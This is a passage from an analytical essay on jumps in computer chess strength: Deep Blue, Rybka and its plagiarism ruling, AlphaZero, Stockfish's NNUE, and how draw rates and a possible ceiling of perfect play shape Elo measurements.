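Software improvements added 242 points over those three years, a gain that would have taken about eight and a half years at the 2001 to 2005 pace. By the end of 2008, the best programs were therefore five or six years ahead of that trend, or between four and nine years allowing for testing error in the earlier pace. Even on unchanged hardware, the combined jump was probably larger than AI Impacts' figure for 2008 alone, but the lead was still less than ten years and built up over three years.

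## How other developers caught up, and what that does to the jumps

Programs on ordinary PCs took about nine years to reach Deep Blue's level, while Rybka's rivals took a little over two years to reach the level of Rybka 3. Of the two jumps, only Rybka's left the frontier permanently higher, even though rivals matched it sooner.

### Nine years to reach Deep Blue

IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the 1997 match, so no later program could play against it. The nearest substitute is a series of matches between programs and leading grandmasters.

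| Date | Programs | Opponents | Programs' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4–4 |
| Early 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Hydra, Fritz 8, Deep Junior | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | 8.5–3.5 |
| November 2005 | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | Khalifman, Ponomariov, Kasimdzhanov | 8–4 |
| Late 2006 | Deep Fritz 10 | Kramnik | 4–2 |

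In 2002 and 2003, PC programs scored 9 out of 18 against Kramnik and Kasparov. This puts them level with the two players, give or take about 110 Elo points. Deep Blue's 1997 score put it 58 points above Kasparov. PC programs may have caught up with Deep Blue by 2003, but the best guess is that they were still about 60 points behind.

They also played under harder conditions than Deep Blue did. Kramnik had several months before the 2002 match to practise against a copy of Fritz, and its programmers could not change the program afterwards. He could also adjourn long games and analyse them overnight with Fritz's help. In 1997, by contrast, Kasparov had not seen Deep Blue's recent games, and IBM's team adjusted the program during the match.

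Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik in 2006 corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. Kramnik was rated about 2750, so Deep Fritz performed at about 2870, almost the same as Deep Blue's 2875. Kramnik lost one game by overlooking a checkmate on the next move in a level position. If he had drawn it, the score would have been 3.5–2.5, the same as Deep Blue's against Kasparov. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ponomariov beat Fritz.

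SSDF's ratings give a similar date. AI Impacts says PC programs passed the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 led the list, while *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* says they did so in 2005, with Shredder 9. The later date fits better, because Shredder 9's rating of 2808 was below Kasparov's peak of 2851. Rybka 1.2, at 2902, was also the first leader above Deep Blue's 2875. The uncertainty about Deep Blue's strength matters more than the choice between those two years. PC programs passed Deep Blue in 2001, after four years, if its rating was at the low end of its range, 2655, but not until 2008 if it was at the high end, 3165.

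In 1997, PC programs were 457 points behind Deep Blue. From their own trend of 50 points a year, a forecaster would have predicted that they would catch up in about nine years. They actually gained 49 points a year from 1997 to 2005, so nothing suggests that Deep Blue's example sped them up.

### Rybka's lead, year by year

Testers updated their lists every few weeks, so Rybka's lead is easier to follow. A user copied CEGT's blitz list onto the chessgames.com page *Rybka (Computer)* in June 2006. The only evidence for the end of that year is a statement by Jeroen Noomen, who prepared Rybka's opening book and so was not neutral. He said in *Rybka's immortal game* that Rybka 2.2 had scored 65% in about 650 test games against Fritz 10.

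CCRL's figures for 2007 come from *The May 4th update of the CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics* and *The December 28th update of the CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics*. Its figures for 2008 and 2009 come from *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)*, *CCRL update (23rd January 2009)* and *CCRL 40/40 and Blitz Ratings updated (28th August 2009)*. The last two rows use the list Lejeune pooled in 2013. A negative number means the rival was ahead.

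| Date | Rybka version | Best engine by another author | Rybka's lead, one processor | Rybka's lead, two or four processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | 1.2f; 2.0 Beta | Hiarcs X50; Deep Shredder 10 | 118 | 129 |
| End of 2006 | 2.2 | Fritz 10 | 108 | |
| May 2007 | 2.3.1 | Zap!Chess Zanzibar | | 57 |
| December 2007 | 2.3.2a | Zappa Mexico | | over 50 |
| August 2008 | 3 | Naum 3.1 | | 160 |
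| January 2009 | 3 | Naum 4 | 90 | 75 |
| August 2009 | 3 | Naum 4 | 93 | 74 |
| December 2010 | 4 | Houdini 1.5 | −59 | −49 |
| Late 2012 | 4 | Houdini 3 | −95 | −106 |

With engines running on several processors, Rybka had lost more than half of its original lead by 2007. The May figure understates Rybka's lead, since Rybka ran on two processors and Zap!Chess on four. That September, Zap!Chess, which had gone back to the name Zappa, beat Rybka 5.5–4.5 in a ten-game match. In the ninth game Rybka was three pawns up and winning, but it went into a drawn ending that it evaluated incorrectly.

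Rybka 3 restored Rybka's lead in August 2008, but Naum 4 halved it within five months. *CCRL update (9th Jan 2009)* (2009) put the gap at 70 points. The gap hardly changed during 2009, when neither engine had a major new version. Other lists agree fairly well. SSDF (2019) rated Naum 4 at 3121 on its four-core machine, 73 points below Rybka 3. In November 2009 Schüle put the gap at 93 points on four processors, and Rybka 3 on one processor was level with Naum 4 on four.

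Only Naum had come that close, though. In the same August 2009 CCRL update, the third-placed engine on one processor, Thinker, was another 83 points below Naum.

Stockfish was improving faster than any of them. In May 2009 Banks listed Stockfish 1.2 at 2891 on one processor, 267 points below Rybka 3. Eight months later, according to a forum post in *CCRL rating lists updated (8th January 2010)* (2010), Stockfish 1.6.2 was rated 3147 on four processors, about 90 points below Rybka 3. The 3147 rating came from 147 games and had a margin of error of 46 points, but even the low end of that range would be a large gain.

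Houdini, by the Belgian programmer Robert Houdart, overtook Rybka in 2010. By then Rybka had led for about five years, and for a little over two years no other author's engine on these lists had matched Rybka 3. Rybka finished second in the first two seasons of TCEC, an online championship for engines, in 2010 and 2011. In 2013 it finished third in one season and eighth in the next.

On SSDF's list, which lacked Houdini, Rybka led until Komodo passed it in 2013, and Stockfish first led in 2015.

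### Five ways to catch up

Between 1997 and 2006, faster PCs closed about half of the speed gap between PC chess programs and Deep Blue, measured in doublings. The fastest PC program of 1997 examined between 140,000 and 350,000 positions a second, and Deep Fritz examined 8 million in 2006. Deep Blue, at 126 to 200 million, was still 16 to 25 times as fast. If Deep Fritz and Deep Blue were equally strong, better software made up for the remaining gap.

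Deep Junior's draw with Kasparov in 2003 supports the same conclusion. Its computer could run at most about 15 billion instructions a second, 1/200 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue.

Chess software improved partly through published ideas, such as the null-move pruning that Deep Blue's builders had left out. But an idea that helps one engine can hurt another. In the 2008 discussion that michiguel quoted, a programmer asked Hyatt whether he had tried the engine Toga's rule of searching deeper after a check only in certain positions. Hyatt said he had, and that part of the rule made his engine, Crafty, weaker, though a similar restriction helped at the very end of its search.

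Open source code lets a developer start from a complete working engine. Toga and Grapefruit were based on Fruit 2.1, and in May 2009 Toga was 48 points above Fruit's last version on CCRL's list. Stockfish began in 2008 as a copy of Tord Romstad's open-source engine Glaurung. The two were 10 points apart in May 2009, so nearly all of Stockfish's later strength came from changes made after the copying.

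Rybka's source code was secret, so other programmers reverse-engineered the program file. An engine called Strelka, released under the name Yuri Osipov, appeared in May 2007, 17 months after the first Rybka beta. Users noticed that it gave the same analysis as Rybka in many positions and shared some of its bugs. Kryukov, in *CCRL Blitz, free single-CPU engines*, listed Strelka at 2871 and the beta at 2953, but this compared a 32-bit Strelka with a 64-bit beta. On CEGT's blitz list, 64-bit code had added 47 to 58 points to three early versions of Rybka, so without that advantage the beta was perhaps 30 points stronger than Strelka.

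IPPOLIT followed in May 2009, nine months after Rybka 3. Its anonymous programmers published the full source code, and Rajlich said they had decompiled Rybka, turning his program file back into readable code. Some chess forums refused to carry material of doubtful legality, so few people knew of the engine until October.

Houdart used IPPOLIT, however. In an interview quoted by Grace, he said that it had provided "a whole array of search and evaluation techniques" and that Stockfish had inspired the way Houdini uses several processors. If Rajlich was right about IPPOLIT, Houdini overtook Rybka partly by using Rybka's methods.

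Testing became much cheaper in 2013, when Stockfish's developers started to use Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays thousands of fast games to test each proposed change. On CCRL's figures, Stockfish gained 379 points between version 3 in 2013 and version 13 in 2021, or 47 a year from software alone. The frontier had gained 30 to 35 a year between Rybka 3 and Houdini 3. Fishtest probably accounts for part of the faster pace, but Stockfish also added a neural network towards the end of the period.

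### The disqualification of Rybka

Rybka itself may have started with code from another engine, Fruit 2.1. Fruit's licence allowed anyone to build on its code, but anyone who distributed the result had to publish the source. Rajlich sold Rybka and kept its code private.

Strelka was an early clue that Rybka might contain code from Fruit. When Osipov, Strelka's programmer, released the source of version 2.0, Rajlich said it was obviously a copy of his first Rybka beta with some improvements. Letouzey, who wrote Fruit, later said that the same code was Fruit with minor changes. If both men were right, Rybka contained a good deal of Fruit. Osipov said he had started from Fruit and tuned the evaluation function to match Rybka's as closely as he could, which would also explain some of Strelka's resemblance to Rybka.

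The chess programmer Zach Wegner spent a year studying a decompiled version of the first beta and concluded that Rajlich had broken Fruit's licence. In January 2011 Letouzey published an open letter asking for more information, and fourteen programmers then told the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) that the evidence was overwhelming. The ICGA set up a panel, which compared the decompiled code with Fruit's.

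On 28 June 2011 the ICGA ruled that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and Crafty. Its rules required entrants to submit original work and to name anyone else whose code they used. The ICGA cancelled Rybka's results in the world championships of 2006 to 2010, including four titles, banned Rajlich for life, and demanded the trophies and prize money back. Rajlich maintained that Rybka's source code was entirely original.

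Critics disputed both the evidence and the procedure. Søren Riis, a computer scientist who moderated Rybka's forum, argued in 2012 that the panel's line-by-line comparisons were misleading or even falsified. He also objected that almost all the panel's members were Rybka's competitors. Mark Watkins, a mathematician, and David Levy, the ICGA's president, published replies defending the findings. Much of the argument was about how to distinguish copying code, which the rules forbade, from reusing ideas, which every programmer did.

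The Dutch computer chess association refused to apply the ban. Ten former participants withdrew from its tournaments in protest, and Rybka won one of those tournaments in 2012. In 2015 the ethics commission of the World Chess Federation found the ICGA guilty of ethical breaches in its disciplinary proceedings and warned it. The ruling concerned the ICGA's conduct and did not establish that Rybka was original.

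The dispute has little effect on the size of the jump. Copying Fruit could at most have made Rybka as strong as Fruit, and Rybka 3 was 242 points stronger on the same computer. But the dispute does affect how we explain Rybka's sudden arrival. In January 2004 an early version finished 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament, and less than two years later Rybka led the rating lists. If the ICGA was right, Rybka first caught up by copying Fruit's open-source code, and only its later gains were a jump.

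### Early progress and lasting gains

Suppose the frontier has been rising by 50 Elo points a year and a new engine suddenly adds 200. The frontier might then stall until the old trend catches up with it, or it might keep rising by 50 points a year from its new level.

| Years after the jump | Old trend | Frontier if it stalls | Frontier if it keeps climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3000 | 3200 | 3200 |
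| 2 | 3100 | 3200 | 3300 |
| 4 | 3200 | 3200 | 3400 |
| 6 | 3300 | 3300 | 3500 |
| 10 | 3500 | 3500 | 3700 |

AI Impacts' method would measure a four-year jump in both columns. But if the frontier stalls after the jump, then four years later it is no higher than it would have been without the jump. If the frontier keeps climbing, it reaches every later level four years sooner than it would have.

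There are cases in between. If the jump is *J* points, the old pace is *g* points a year and the new pace is *p*, the old trend catches up after

J / (g − p) years

With *J* = 200 and *g* = 50, the trend catches up in four years if progress stops completely and in eight if it continues at 25 points a year. The trend never catches up if the new pace is at least as fast as the old one.

Deep Blue fits the first pattern. IBM built no successor, and PC programs, improving at their usual pace, took nine years to reach its level. A ranking of all machines would have shown a jump in 1997 and then no progress until 2005 or 2006.

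Hydra complicates this a little. If it was as strong in 2005 as its result against Adams suggests, special-purpose machines still had a large advantage then, but that advantage came from spending more and disappeared when people stopped building them.

How we read Rybka's case depends on which record we use. On SSDF's list, the frontier appears to have stalled and then rejoined the trend. Extending the old pace of 56.7 points a year from 2007 gives 3275 for 2013, compared with an actual figure of 3241. But SSDF switched to a much faster computer in 2008, after seven years with the old one, and ran its leading programs on the new machine until 2016. That schedule would have produced a rise and a stall even if software had improved steadily.

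The next table leaves out the effect of hardware. It starts from Fruit's rating on SSDF's old Athlon and extends the 2001 to 2005 pace of 28 points a year. The last two ratings are estimates, made by adding Houdini's lead over Rybka 3 on the 2013 pooled list to Rybka 3's rating on the Athlon.

| End of | Old software trend | Strongest engine | Points ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2830 | 2830 | 0 |
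| 2006 | 2858 | 2908 | 50 |
| 2007 | 2886 | 2923 | 37 |
| 2008 | 2914 | 3072 | 158 |
| 2010 | 2970 | 3167 | 197 |
| 2012 | 3026 | 3203 | 177 |

If software had stalled after Rybka 3, its lead over the trend would have shrunk to 46 points by the end of 2012. Instead, the lead was slightly larger than in 2008. Even if the true pace before Rybka was 35 points a year, the frontier in 2012 was still 128 points ahead of the trend. The gain from Rybka's jump in software therefore lasted at least four years. The last figures are rough because they combine two lists, but an error large enough to remove the whole lead is unlikely.

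This also explains part of the worst forecast in SSDF's record. That forecast, made at the end of 2008, predicted 3573 for 2013 and was 332 points too high. If SSDF had tested Houdini 3, its frontier would have been around 3340 and the error about 230. Most of the remaining error came from treating a change of computer as a yearly event.

When an engine first jumps ahead, nobody can tell from its rating alone which pattern will follow. The cause of the jump gives some indication. A hardware lead fades unless the owner keeps buying hardware, while other developers can build on a better method once they learn how it works.

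### The frontier, the leader's advantage and the typical engine

When other developers catch up, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival always shrinks, but top playing strength rises only if they add something of their own, as happened with Houdini. A perfect copy of Rybka 3 would have ended Rybka's lead without raising top playing strength.

Most engines were much weaker than the leaders. In Banks's list of May 2009, Rybka 3 was 101 points ahead of Naum 4 on one processor, but 635 points ahead of the median of the 153 ranked engines. That median engine, at 2523, was weaker than Nimzo 8, a commercial program from 2000. Many of these programs were hobby projects whose authors were not trying to win championships. Still, three and a half years after Rybka appeared, the typical engine lacked the techniques that made the best engines strong.

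If rivals catch up with a jump at their usual pace, the jump was small, but if they speed up, its methods have probably spread. In SSDF's ratings on Athlon hardware, the best engine not written by Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, rose from 2830 at the end of 2005 (Fruit) to 2996 three years later (Naum 4). That is 55 points a year, twice the pace of the preceding four years. At the old pace, Naum would have been 82 points weaker and more than twice as far behind Rybka 3.

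So the jump was not small, and its methods probably spread, at least to the strongest competitors, though the ratings can't show how they spread. Naum's author may have learned from Rybka, but he and Rajlich could also both have benefited from Fruit's published code or from cheaper testing. PC programs had shown no such acceleration after 1997, which makes sense because Deep Blue's advantage lay mainly in its chips, which other developers didn't have access to.

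Grace doubted the common claim that open-source engines brought a burst of progress, because she saw no general improvement after 2008 that sharing could explain. She underestimated progress in those years, but her doubt is still partly justified, because the best engines improved between 2008 and 2012 at about the same pace as before Fruit and Rybka. Open code clearly helped newcomers reach the top, but there is little evidence that it made the best engines improve faster before Fishtest.

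Language models raise the same question, because some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download and others keep theirs private. If the open models were always three months behind the closed ones, their lag would be much shorter than Naum 4's in January 2009, when its 75-point deficit equaled about two and a half years of software progress at the pace of the time. But progress at the frontier could still be either smooth or sudden, because the open models would reproduce every jump three months later.

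## Neural networks since 2017 and the approach to perfect play

AlphaZero beat the best conventional engine in 2017 and again in 2018, but its Elo lead equaled little more than a year of normal progress. Stockfish made a clearer jump in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network and gained roughly two to four years of normal progress in one release. By then the top engines were drawing most of their games, and improvements had begun to produce smaller gains on rating lists.

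### How AlphaZero chooses a move

A conventional engine examines tens of millions of positions a second and scores each with a quick, crude formula. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many and scored them with a large neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero worked.

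The network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and an expected result *v*, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The search makes many passes down the tree from the current position, favoring moves that have a high *p*, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't often tried. At the end of each pass, it adds *v* for the position reached to the average for every move on the path. Alpha-beta search has to refute each alternative before dropping it, but AlphaZero can spend almost no time on moves to which the network gives a low probability.

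AlphaZero learned from games against itself, starting with random play and the rules of chess. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the actual result and *π* is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term is small when the network predicts results well, and the second when it favours the moves that the search favoured. The search usually chooses better than the network alone would, so the network improves by imitating it, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

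AlphaZero trained for nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four. However, DeepMind used 5,000 of its TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to generate the games, so the training took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on a single chip. Stockfish's development also used a great deal of computing power. According to the release notes for Stockfish 11, one volunteer connected a whole data centre to Fishtest in 2019, which at its peak played 25,600 games a minute.

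### The matches against Stockfish

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a second, longer match, which DeepMind published in 2018. The opponent in both matches was Stockfish 8, from November 2016.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time limit | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a side, plus 15 seconds a move |
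| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored positions | 44 cores, 32 GB for stored positions |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| Positions a second, AlphaZero and Stockfish | 80,000 and 70 million | 60,000 and 60 million |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo (95% range) | 100 (68 to 134) | 52 (44 to 60) |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the first result "not particularly meaningful". In a statement that the forum user Pineta copied into *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, he objected to the engine's settings and to the fixed minute per move. His team had worked hard to make Stockfish recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, and a fixed limit made that work useless. Others complained about the small memory and the lack of an opening book. ChessBase also noticed that 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins came with White, and that it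 lost short matches with Black in three of the ten openings tested, though it always won clearly with the colours reversed.

One commenter on the Princeton CITP blog thought these handicaps so severe that AlphaZero deserved a rating of only about 2780. Felten doubted that it was nearly that low, and the second match proved him right. DeepMind gave Stockfish the settings it had used to win TCEC, the online engine championship, and let it manage its own time. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half, which suggests that the first conditions had hurt Stockfish, but AlphaZero still won 26 times as many games as it lost. It also beat a January 2018 version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, though *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games with White.

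### How far AlphaZero was ahead

The hardware is hard to compare because Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero would have been very slow on ordinary processors. DeepMind compared one of AlphaZero's TPUs to a Titan V graphics card, and ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* rated that card nearly equal to one that cost $1,200. AlphaZero therefore ran on roughly the equivalent of a server with four expensive gaming cards, a much smaller hardware advantage than Deep Blue had over PCs.

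AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so even a tenfold advantage in hardware would not explain the win. This comparison does not account for the computing power used in training, however, and no one else had spent 45,000 chip-hours teaching a network to play chess.

AlphaZero's lead can be converted into years using the ordinary pace of progress. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions on the same processor and with the same opening book, at three time limits. From version 8 to version 11, Stockfish gained 32 to 41 points a year, depending on the time limit. A lead of 52 points over Stockfish 8 was therefore worth 1.3 to 1.6 years. Stockfish 8 was already more than a year old when the match took place, so by this calculation AlphaZero was only slightly ahead of the ordinary pace of progress.

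That seems too low for a program that almost never lost. The calculation compares a lead in very slow games with gains in fast ones, and slow games between strong engines nearly all end in draws. Because 839 of the 1,000 games were drawn, AlphaZero's lead could not have exceeded 56 points even if it had won the other 161. Its 52-point lead is enough to establish that it was clearly better than Stockfish 8, but not how much better.

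### From Leela Chess Zero to NNUE

AlphaZero never appeared on the rating lists because DeepMind did not release it, but volunteers used its published method to build Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0. Lc0 won a season of TCEC less than two years after the preprint. PC programs had taken far longer to catch up with Deep Blue. Stockfish, still without a neural network, won the next final in October 2019 against another neural-network engine, whose developers described it as an evolution of Lc0. The Stockfish team put version 11 about 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero, while Computer Chess Index ratings put the gain at 104 to 131 points. Conventional engines may therefore have passed AlphaZero by early 2020, though nobody could arrange a match to test this.

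The larger change came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, a small network that replaced the handwritten evaluation function in shogi engines. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, some of those engines already used a search based on Stockfish's, and programmers later added the network to Stockfish.

NNUE is fast because most of its input stays the same from one position to the next. When a knight moves, the engine can subtract the effect of a knight on the old square and add the effect of one on the new square, without recalculating the whole first layer. The engine can therefore run the network on an ordinary processor inside an alpha-beta search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on Stockfish-style evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to a moderate depth. The network learned to estimate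 the result of such a search without running one, and the engine then used those estimates to search deeper.

The new evaluation entered Stockfish's code on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 very fast games, Stockfish was 93 points stronger with the network than without it. Version 12 followed in September, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reported a gain of about 130 points over version 11.

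Computer Chess Index allows a comparison with ordinary progress. The table takes Stockfish's pace from version 8 to version 11 as the ordinary rate and subtracts the seven and a half months that passed before version 12.

| Time for each side's game, plus a small increment | Earlier pace, points a year | Gain of version 12 | Years of progress | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
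| 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

This jump was about as large as Rybka 3's, which equaled 3.3 years of progress on SSDF's unchanged Athlon. Some of the gain came from other changes made since January, but the August tests leave little doubt that the network was the main cause.

In a 2021 debate (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Yudkowsky guessed that progress in computer chess had jumped with DeepMind's Alpha programs. Christiano replied that he didn't yet know the effect of neural networks. The last rating in his SSDF series came from an engine with an early network, and he wanted to see another rating after developers had refined it.

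That extra rating would have misled him. SSDF's top rating rose by only 5 points in 2021, but on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained another 76 to 122 points between version 12 and version 14.1, released in October 2021. The two steps together put Stockfish 2.3 to 5.6 years ahead of its earlier pace. Yudkowsky was right that neural networks brought a jump, though it came almost three years after AlphaZero's first match and amounted to less than ten years of progress. Christiano was right to wait for refined networks, which added nearly as much as the first ones.

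The two lines of development later merged. In 2024 Stockfish removed the last of its handwritten evaluation, and Stockfish 18's networks learned from over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0. On CCRL's September 2026 list for shuffled starting positions, Banks put Lc0 13 points below Stockfish 18, within the margin of error.

### Why draws hide progress

A draw gives each engine half a point even when one is much stronger, so a higher share of draws lowers the maximum rating gap that a match result can show.

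| Share of games drawn | Best possible score | Largest possible lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |

Stronger engines and slower games both produce more draws, which can hold down an engine's Elo lead even when it wins a larger share of the decisive games. This happened in the two August 2020 tests of NNUE. In the faster test, 45% of games were drawn, and the network won 2.8 games for each loss and led by 93 Elo. In the other, with twice the time and eight threads, 61% were drawn. The network won 4.8 games for each loss, but its lead was slightly smaller, at 89 Elo.

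Silver and colleagues point out that draws make Elo gaps smaller in chess than in shogi or Go. AlphaZero won 91% of its shogi games against the engine Elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo points, though Elmo may also have been weaker at shogi than Stockfish was at chess.

SSDF is affected most because its games are much slower than those on other lists. Between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 16, the gain on Computer Chess Index falls from 357 to 224 to 181 points as the time limit gets longer. On the final SSDF list, Sandin puts the same two versions 53 points apart, with a margin of error of about 60. SSDF's stall after 2020 is therefore weak evidence that engines had stopped improving. The effect wasn't uniform, though. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* reports that a Komodo with NNUE was over 100 points stronger than the best version without it.

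### Unbalanced openings

Testers can get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side. Each engine plays the position once as White and once as Black, so neither benefits overall. If White's advantage is close to the amount needed to win, the stronger engine will win more often as White and lose less often as Black.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the result depends on the sum of White's opening advantage, the difference in strength between the engines, and luck, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A side wins if the sum favours it by more than 2; otherwise the game is a draw. One engine is always stronger by 0.3.

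| White's opening advantage | Games drawn | Stronger engine's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 12 |
| 1 | 83% | 26 |
| 2 | 50% | 41 |
| 3 | 17% | 25 |
| 4 | 3% | 6 |

The difference in strength is the same in every row, but the measured lead more than triples when the opening is on the border between a win and a draw. When the opening favors White even more, the lead shrinks again because White wins whichever engine plays White.

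Another approach is to ignore draws and count only wins and losses. Ed Schröder recalculated one of his lists this way in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, a forum discussion started by Blass (2021). Larry Kaufman's rule of thumb is that rating gains measured this way are about twice as large as those from openings near the border between a win and a draw. The next table applies his rule and compares the results with ratings that count draws.

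| How the gain is measured | Stockfish 11 to 12 | Stockfish 12 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Schröder's list without draws | 286 | 164 |
| Openings near the border, by Kaufman's rule | 143 | 82 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8 seconds | 168 | 37 |
| Computer Chess Index, 1 minute | 105 | 46 |
| Computer Chess Index, 2 minutes 24 seconds | 90 | 10 |
| SSDF, tournament pace | 18 | 22 |

The figures without draws are rough, with margins of error of around 85 points, but the choice of test clearly changes the apparent rate of progress. A forecaster who used SSDF would conclude that NNUE had made almost no difference, while the list without draws shows a very large jump followed by another big gain within six months.

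This makes it risky to join one list to another, or to continue a series after its testers change the openings. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a 2024 discussion that Banks began, the programmer Dann Corbit complained that one popular list no longer measured regular chess, which made recent progress hard to follow. TCEC also uses unbalanced openings. When DeepMind tested AlphaZero from TCEC's positions, both engines lost more games, though AlphaZero still won the match convincingly.

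### Felten's ceiling

Unbalanced openings can make differences between engines visible again, but no engine can play better than perfectly. In January 2018, Felten used this limit to predict that the growth in chess ratings would soon level off.

Felten's argument starts from how often a player makes a mistake, meaning a move that worsens the result that best play would give. He estimated that a player who makes a mistake in 1% of positions would get through half of all fifty-move games without one. Against a perfect opponent, that player would score half the points in those games and, at worst, none in the others. Its overall score would be at least 25%, so the perfect player's rating could be at most about 200 points higher.

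His estimate was cautious. If mistakes occur independently, the player makes none in 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of games. The table gives the results for other error rates.

| Mistakes per move | Games without a mistake | Lowest score against perfect play | Perfect player's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 39% | 78 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |

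Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% brings the engine up to 116 points closer to perfection, but the next halving brings it only 67 points closer. The rating curve would therefore flatten even if accuracy improved steadily.

A perfect opponent could aim for positions in which this particular engine goes wrong, so the error rate from ordinary games may be too low. Regan avoids this problem by starting from the share of games that an engine could draw against any strategy. He adds that the engine might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random to keep an opponent from planning around its fixed weaknesses. His version is sounder, but nobody can measure that share without a perfect opponent.

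Felten put the rating of perfect play at about 3600, a figure he attributed to Regan's research. He put Stockfish at about 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, ratings could keep rising for only a couple of years, and he expected them to level off within a few years. A correspondence master replied that AlphaZero's new style of play seemed to refute the idea that engines were near the limit, and suggested testing engines on positions with seven pieces or fewer, where complete tables show every mistake.

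### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

Recent ratings can't confirm or refute a limit of 3600, because each list has its own scale. Schüle reported a rating of 3612 for Stockfish 18 on CEGT's list in February 2026, while the engine's ratings on CCRL's lists that year ranged from about 3650 to over 4090. CCRL (2026) rated the slightly older Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in blitz games with eight processors.

The shape of the curve is a fairer test of Felten's forecast. Computer Chess Index covers Stockfish 9, released in February 2018, through Stockfish 18, released eight years later.

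| Time for each side's game | Points a year, February 2018 to October 2021 | Points a year, October 2021 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 98 | 25 |
| 1 minute | 78 | 11 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 56 | 14 |

Rating growth sped up for almost four years after Felten predicted it would level off, then slowed to well below its earlier pace. He was right that it would slow but expected this too early, because he didn't allow for a new method. Stockfish gained between 268 and 470 points over the eight years, more than the 200 he thought it had left to gain. Engines may be closer to the ceiling in slower games. SSDF's frontier rose by 180 points from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023, partly because of a faster computer, and most of the rise came by 2020.

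Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, proposed a higher limit in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026). He argued that chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough engine can always draw and no opponent can surpass it. He estimated that engines reach this point at around 4000. In about 2010, one reader had estimated 3800 by extrapolating the rising share of draws, a figure he now thought slightly too high. In Banks's discussion, another forum member estimated 4200 from similar charts.

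Friedel's reasoning supports the existence of a limit, but he gives no calculation for the number. CCRL's September list already had the engine Reckless at 4101, though for games from shuffled starting positions and on that list's own scale. A perfect player's rating would also depend on its opponents. If they could all draw nearly every game against it, its rating would be only slightly higher than theirs.

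Stockfish had not reached perfect play by 2026 either. Stockfish 19, released that September, won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18 (a pair is the same opening played once with each colour). Version 18 was therefore still making mistakes that lost it games, at least under the team's test conditions.

Progress can also be measured in computing power, which draws don't compress in the same way. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 17, from September 2024, could analyse at least six times as fast as version 14, from July 2021, at roughly the same quality. That is equivalent to computer speed doubling every 15 months. In Hippke's test, the software improvements from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 were equivalent to a doubling about every 19 months. The recent figure is approximate and the team's own, but it is no evidence of a slowdown in software improvement,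 even though Stockfish's rating in one-minute games rose by only 61 points between versions 14 and 17.
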